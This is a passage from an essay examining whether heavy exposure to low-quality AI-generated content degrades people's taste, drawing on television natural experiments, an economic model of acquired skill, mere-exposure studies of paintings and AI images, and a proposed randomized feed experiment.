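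One of the study's minor results is more relevant to taste. Each year of preschool television reduced the number of books pupils read over the summer by 0.076 standard deviations. This result is only marginally significant, and the number of books doesn't measure their quality. But it could still reflect a lasting change in how willing people are to read, so it is worth testing properly.

Italy later had a second natural experiment when it replaced analogue television with digital, area by area, between 2008 and 2012. In *More Channels, Lower Scores*, Caria, Checchi and colleagues (2026) found that the supply of cartoons and other children's entertainment across all channels rose from 12.3 to 179.4 hours a day. Two years after the switch, pupils' scores had fallen by 0.08 standard deviations in literacy and 0.12 in maths, relative to those in areas that hadn't yet switched. The losses seemed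 larger in primary schools.

If the new channels took time away from learning, they should have done most harm to children who had their afternoons free. Literacy scores fit this pattern, falling by 0.15 standard deviations among primary pupils who attended school only in the morning and hardly at all among those who stayed all day. But maths scores fell by about the same amount in both groups, so lost study time can't be the whole explanation.

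The switch also gave children an educational channel, Rai Scuola. Viewing of two entertainment channels rose from about 5 minutes a day to nearly 30, while viewing of Rai Scuola stayed close to zero. Children preferred cartoons when both were equally easy to reach. But they ignored Rai Scuola from the start, so their preference doesn't show that watching cartoons had reduced their interest in educational programs.

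More television doesn't always lower scores. Caria and colleagues cite a study of Britain's digital switchover in which 11-year-olds scored higher afterwards, perhaps because television replaced riskier pastimes such as drinking.

### Appreciation as a learned skill

Economists have a theory of how easy entertainment could change what people later choose. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, asked why people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Their answer is that listening builds skill, and skill makes each later hour more rewarding. In their model, a person produces "music appreciation" from time and skill:

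$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

*M* is the appreciation a person gets in period *j*, *t* is the time spent listening, and *S* is skill, which depends on past appreciation and education (*E*). As skill grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time, so people seek more of it. Stigler and Becker, who jokingly define good music as music that educated people like, suggest that this is why educated people listen to more of it.

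The same model can run in reverse. Suppose that an hour of difficult music gives a listener as many units of enjoyment as the listener has skill, so *M* = *S* × *t*. Each year a fifth of the skill fades, but practice restores some of it:

$$S_{\text{next}} = 0.8\,S + 0.04\,M$$

The listener starts with a skill of 5 and spends five hours a week on difficult music. Practice then adds 0.04 × 25, or 1, which exactly replaces the skill that fades. Easy music always gives 4 units an hour and requires no skill, so the listener prefers difficult music.

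Then a new app starts playing easy songs automatically. The listener often doesn't bother to change them, and time spent on difficult music drops to one hour a week.

| | Enjoyment from an hour of difficult music | Enjoyment from an hour of easy music |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After one year | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| After two years | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| After three years | 3.0 | 4.0 |

For the first year or so, the listener only tolerates the easy songs and would still enjoy an hour of difficult music more. By the end of the second year, the listener prefers the easy songs. Going back to five hours a week wouldn't reverse this, because it would only keep skill at 3.5. Ten hours a week for a year would raise it to 4.2.

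Stigler and Becker would say that only this listener's skill changed, not the listener's tastes. An article in Mises Daily objects that their definition of taste rules out any change in it. If taste includes a lasting tendency to choose better work, the listener's taste has declined.

The listener would have lost just as much skill by spending those four hours gardening, so the easy songs themselves did no damage. Someone who already listened only to easy music would have had no skill to lose. If the easy songs grew dull with repetition, so that an hour of them gave only 3 units, the listener would still prefer difficult music after two years. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the process is possible.

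### From television to slop

If this history is a guide, AI slop will affect taste mainly by replacing activities that build skill. Someone who switches from human-made cat videos to AI ones should lose little, but a child who watches AI ones instead of reading could lose more. Kapwing found that slop was most common in TikTok's videos for children. For adults, the Italian evidence suggests new habits more than lost ability.

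Television is a weak comparison for AI videos, partly because it added to the time people spent on media. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a survey of Boston children in 1950 and 1951 in which those with a television spent about an hour and a half more each day on media in total, and less on reading and homework. AI videos mostly enter feeds that people already scroll. Unless AI videos make people scroll for longer, their effect is probably smaller than the television studies suggest.

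Personalised feeds also select content differently from broadcasters. When Italy had only a few channels, RAI could schedule a documentary where people would come across it by accident. A feed can keep giving difficult music to a keen listener, while someone who sticks to easy songs may never hear anything else. Feeds could therefore widen the gap between people with more and less skill without changing average taste much.

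Unlike television, AI also lets audiences make things. If making music broadens people's taste, music generators might broaden it too, but typing a prompt may not teach someone what learning the piano does.

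## Does repeated exposure to poor work lower people's standards?

Seeing a picture repeatedly can make people like it more, but in one experiment with paintings that critics despise, repeated viewing made people like the paintings less. In an experiment with AI-generated pictures, how much people liked them barely changed after three viewings. None of these studies measured people's taste before and after months of exposure to AI content, so they can't show whether low-quality AI content lowers people's standards.

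### Liking what is familiar

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after seeing it repeatedly. Researchers have found it with simple shapes, nonsense words and Chinese characters shown to people who can't read them, and it doesn't require people to remember what they saw. If the effect also applies to low-quality AI-generated content, people should come to like that content more as they see more of it.

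Cutting (2003) tested whether the effect helps famous paintings stay famous. He took 66 Impressionist pictures from the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte and paired each with another by the same artist, similar in subject, style and date. He and an assistant spent 20 months looking for reproductions in Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 in 980 books. The most obscure pictures had two reproductions each, while Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* had 282.

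When 166 students chose the picture they liked better from pairs of pictures, they picked the one that had been reproduced more often 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, and those who had never taken an art history course showed the same preference as those who had. The preference was stronger when one picture had been reproduced many times more often than the other.

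Better pictures may get into more books, so the students may have been responding to quality. Cutting therefore showed some of the pairs to children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art. They chose the more reproduced picture 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and seemed to prefer bright colours. This suggests that the adults had acquired their preference, but they could have done so either by learning to judge paintings or by seeing these particular ones.

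Cutting dealt with this problem more directly in a classroom experiment. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed students a dozen or so of the pictures for about two seconds each. Over the term, they saw the less reproduced picture in each pair four times and the other one once. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) report in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* that these students chose the less reproduced pictures more often than students who hadn't seen the slides. Both groups judged the same pairs, so the quality of the pictures can't explain the difference. About eight seconds of viewing per picture, spread over a term, was apparently enough to shift the students' preferences.

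But all of these paintings were by admired artists, and someone who comes to prefer one Monet to another doesn't have worse taste than before. Cutting later explained in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism* that he had left quality out of his account because he didn't know how to measure it, and that it probably matters.

### Exposure to paintings that critics despise

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues studied the effect of repeated exposure to bad paintings. For bad art, they used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". For good art, they used lesser-known paintings by the English artist John Everett Millais, with roughly similar subjects and colours. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* names Kinkade's *A Peaceful Retreat* and Millais's *Blow, Blow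 Thou Winter Wind* among the pictures.

More than 100 students at the University of Leeds took part. Over seven weeks of classes, 57 of them saw the paintings, some once and some four or five times, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how much they liked each of 60 pictures on a ten-point scale.

The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* says that students liked Millais's paintings more after exposure, while *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) says that their ratings of his work didn't change significantly. In their own summary, Meskin and colleagues say only that liking for Millais didn't fall, which fits both accounts. None of the three gives the size of the changes.

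Meskin compares the Kinkade paintings to badly made beer, which may seem fine at the first sip but not after a few glasses. On this view, the students gradually noticed the garish colours and hackneyed subjects. If the same happens with slop, exposure could improve people's taste, as they learn to notice the stock poses and swelling piano music in their feeds.

But the students may have got bored. They rated how much they liked the pictures, and a lower rating doesn't show that they had noticed any faults. Exposure might also strengthen people's initial reaction. Cutting cites a 1972 experiment in which seeing abstract paintings repeatedly could make people like them more or less, depending on whether their first response was favourable. Meskin and colleagues argue against treating the Kinkades as "negative" in the sense psychologists usually mean, but people can find a picture mildly annoying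 without finding it repulsive.

Cutting objects that one bad artist can't represent all bad art. He would want at least two bad artists and two good ones, all from the same period, with similar results for both artists in each pair. Kinkade's *A Peaceful Retreat* dates from 2002 and *Blow, Blow Thou Winter Wind* from 1892, so students may have tired of something about Kinkade's style other than its quality. Even so, Cutting accepts that exposure might work differently for good and bad art.

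The choice of Kinkade also rested largely on the artistic judgement of three of the four researchers, though many critics agreed with them. It would have been better to have outside experts rate the pictures who didn't know who had painted them.

A more serious problem is how the researchers selected bad art for further experiments. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan but dropped him when they came to like his pictures more, reasoning that if his work were bad, they would have come to like it less. This makes the theory impossible to refute, because researchers can reclassify any bad picture that people come to like as good. The Kinkade result isn't affected, since the researchers chose those pictures on other grounds, but a follow-up that selected bad art this way would almost certainly confirm that result.

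### Repeated viewing of AI pictures

*The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences* (Smith, 2025) reports two experiments on repeated exposure to AI pictures. Smith used the image generator DALL·E 2 to make 42 surrealist landscapes, leaving out any with obvious faults. Each participant saw some of them three times, for a few seconds each time, and then rated all 42 from 1 to 5.

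| | Participants | Average liking, new pictures | Average liking, repeated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 88 | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| Second experiment | 303 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

In the second experiment, repetition raised liking by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.07. This rules out any sizeable rise or fall in liking after three viewings. In the first experiment, participants had also appeared to find repeated pictures more likely to be human-made, but this effect disappeared in the larger sample.

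The two groups rated the same pictures about five months apart, which gives a small check on whether people's opinions of AI art were changing. Average liking for the new pictures hardly changed, but five months is a short time, and the groups were made up of different people.

Repetition may affect some responses more than others. In another of Smith's experiments, people saw abstract paintings three times each, then rated these and new paintings on either how much they liked them or how much the paintings moved them. Average liking was almost the same for repeated and new paintings (2.97 and 2.98 out of 5), but the repeated ones moved people less (2.96 versus 3.19), a reliable difference. The lack of any gain in liking is striking because Smith had chosen the 20 paintings that gained most from repetition in an earlier experiment.

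Smith notes that both major reviews of the research found no reliable mere exposure effect for paintings. In an older experiment, five viewings made Chinese characters more attractive, but not abstract paintings. One explanation is that people want to explore a painting, and brief, repeated glimpses frustrate them.

Smith suggests that exposure may have increased liking in Cutting's classroom because the gaps between viewings gave students time to connect a picture with other experiences. In three further experiments, people found paintings more moving when they brought back personal memories. Klinge and colleagues similarly argue that kitsch can gain value from personal memories, so that an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet is precious to someone who was happy in Paris but worthless to anyone else.

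Slop could become likeable in this way too. Someone who spent a summer laughing at AI fruit dramas with friends might feel fond of the dramas for years while still knowing they are bad.

Feeds also differ from these experiments because they rarely repeat a clip and usually show different clips of the same kind. Cutting describes an experiment with Chinese characters and polygons in which people came to like the ones they had seen and, to a lesser extent, new ones of the same type. He suggests testing this with art by showing people many landscapes by Sisley and then asking whether they like other Sisleys more. Smith's and Meskin's experiments did not test whether exposure changes how people rate new pictures of the same kind, which is the question that matters most for slop.

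### Does slop make better work look better?

Seeing poor work might also raise people's opinion of good work by contrast. The researchers who gave 28 images random "AI" and "human" labels tested this in later experiments. In one, 405 people each rated two paintings. People rated the second painting, labelled as human-made, higher when the first had an AI label than when both had human labels. The paintings were the same in both cases.

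The result held up in two more experiments, which measured creativity directly, one with 789 participants and the other with a representative sample of 709 Americans. The second drew its paintings from the larger set of images, and its test statistic implies a small effect (*d* of roughly 0.2). In a final experiment, in 2023, contrast also affected how much credit people gave the human artist in a human–AI collaboration. They attributed 54% of the work to the artist if they had just seen a painting with an AI label, and 37% if they had just seen one with a human label.

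These experiments varied the stated maker of the first painting, not its quality, so they don't show that slop makes people appreciate good art. There may be no such effect when slop carries no label. The experiments also measured responses straight after a single painting, when the contrast was fresh.

The researchers see the higher ratings as good news for human artists, but people who rate the same painting higher than before may be applying a lower standard. Similarly, a teacher who has just read ten terrible essays may be too generous to an average one. If slop had this effect, people might become easier to please, and mediocre human work would benefit along with the best.

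If people rate human-made work higher after seeing slop, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether they appreciate the work more or have lowered their standards. Asking them to choose between two human-made works, one better than the other, could help. If slop made both look better by the same amount, people would still choose the better one as often as before.

### Changes that can resemble falling taste

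Recommendation systems can change what people watch without changing what they like. To find out whether a feed full of AI fruit dramas has changed someone's preferences, researchers would have to offer the same varied selection of videos to that person and to someone whose feed had stayed mixed, then compare what they chose.

The loss of variety in AI writing is a change in supply, and readers may get sick of the stock stories rather than come to prefer them. Similarly, if human writers began to imitate AI, their work would become more alike whether or not readers' tastes had changed.

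People also worry that short videos make it harder to concentrate. Even if they do, someone who can no longer sit through a two-hour film might still recognise that it is better than a forty-second clip, and might still choose the better of two such clips. That would be a loss of patience rather than a lowering of standards, though it could cut the person off from a lot of good work. A test that offered a choice between a long good film and a short bad one couldn't distinguish between the two effects.

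Differences between age groups are hard to interpret too. Teenagers in Luminate's 2026 survey were much more positive about AI content on social media than people in their early twenties. The teenagers may have grown used to it, or they may enjoy novelty and grow out of it. Children and adults in Cutting's research also had different preferences, but that isn't evidence that the children's taste had declined. Comparing 15-year-olds in 2026 with 15-year-olds in 2031 would remove the difference in age, but the two groups would still differ in many ways besides their exposure to slop.

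### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would change how much slop people see, leave the rest of their feed alone and test their taste before and after. Researchers could randomly assign adults who regularly watch short videos to one of four feeds for six months:

- 10% slop
- 35% slop
- 60% slop, close to the share that Kapwing counted on a new TikTok account
- 10% slop, plus enough equally poor human-made videos to bring the total to 60%

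The last group would show whether any effect comes from AI or from bad videos in general. A panel would decide what counts as poor by rating each video without knowing who made it. The researchers would also match the videos for length and subject. They would tell participants that the study was about social media feeds and would not mention taste.

The test would measure both parts of taste, recognising better work and choosing it, using pairs of unfamiliar works that the panel had also rated. Both works in a pair should be the same length. As Cutting advises, the pairs should include several creators at each level of quality.

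Some pairs should resemble the slop in the feeds, and others should be songs or short stories. If people became worse at judging AI animal videos but judged stories as well as before, the damage would be limited to the kind of content they had seen. Participants would take a version of the test at the start, after six months, and again six months after their feeds returned to normal.

The possible effects of slop should produce different results:

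| Effect of slop on viewers | Recognising the better work | Choosing the better work | Six months after the slop stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| They grow to like it | No change | Less often | Depends on how lasting the liking is |
| They learn to see its faults | More often | More often | Mostly lasts |
| They get bored with it | No change | More often, if the worse work resembles slop | Fades |
| Other work looks better by contrast | No change | No change between two human-made works, but both get higher ratings | Fades |
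| They lose practice with better work | Less often | Less often | Recovers if they practise again |
| They stop searching for better work | No change | No change | No change |

The last row covers the decline in selectivity in economic models. The test wouldn't detect this decline because it shows participants both works, so they don't have to search. Researchers would also need to record how much participants search in their own feeds.

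The follow-up matters because preferences can change temporarily. Klinge and colleagues describe a model in which people want more kitsch when they feel vulnerable and less when they feel secure. If a feed made people anxious, they might choose sentimental videos for a few weeks without a lasting change in taste.

Such a study would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

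$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group. But participants would also see slop elsewhere. If they did half of their viewing on other apps, where 35% of the content was slop, the 60% group would see 47.5% slop overall and the 10% group 22.5%, so the difference in exposure would be 25 points instead of 50. If the effect shrank in proportion, to 0.1, the study would need about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 in total, before allowing for dropouts. Using everyone's first test score as a baseline would reduce that number.

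This is ambitious but possible, since Stray, Baker and colleagues' browser-extension experiment lasted as long and had more participants. Short videos would be harder to study, because many people watch them in phone apps that a browser extension can't alter. The researchers would probably need help from a platform, which might not welcome the results.

They should also decide in advance how small a change would be too small to matter. Smith did this for the AI pictures, so the larger experiment could support the conclusion that three viewings make practically no difference to how much people like a picture. Without such a limit, critics of slop could say that any study that found no harm was too small to detect it, and defenders could treat any inconclusive result as proof that slop is harmless.

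Children may be more important to study than adults, given the evidence from television, but few parents would agree to a feed with extra slop. Researchers could instead remove most of the slop from the feeds of randomly chosen children and leave other children's feeds unchanged. If the children with less slop became better than the others at recognising good stories, or more willing to choose them, that would be strong evidence that ordinary feeds were holding the others back.
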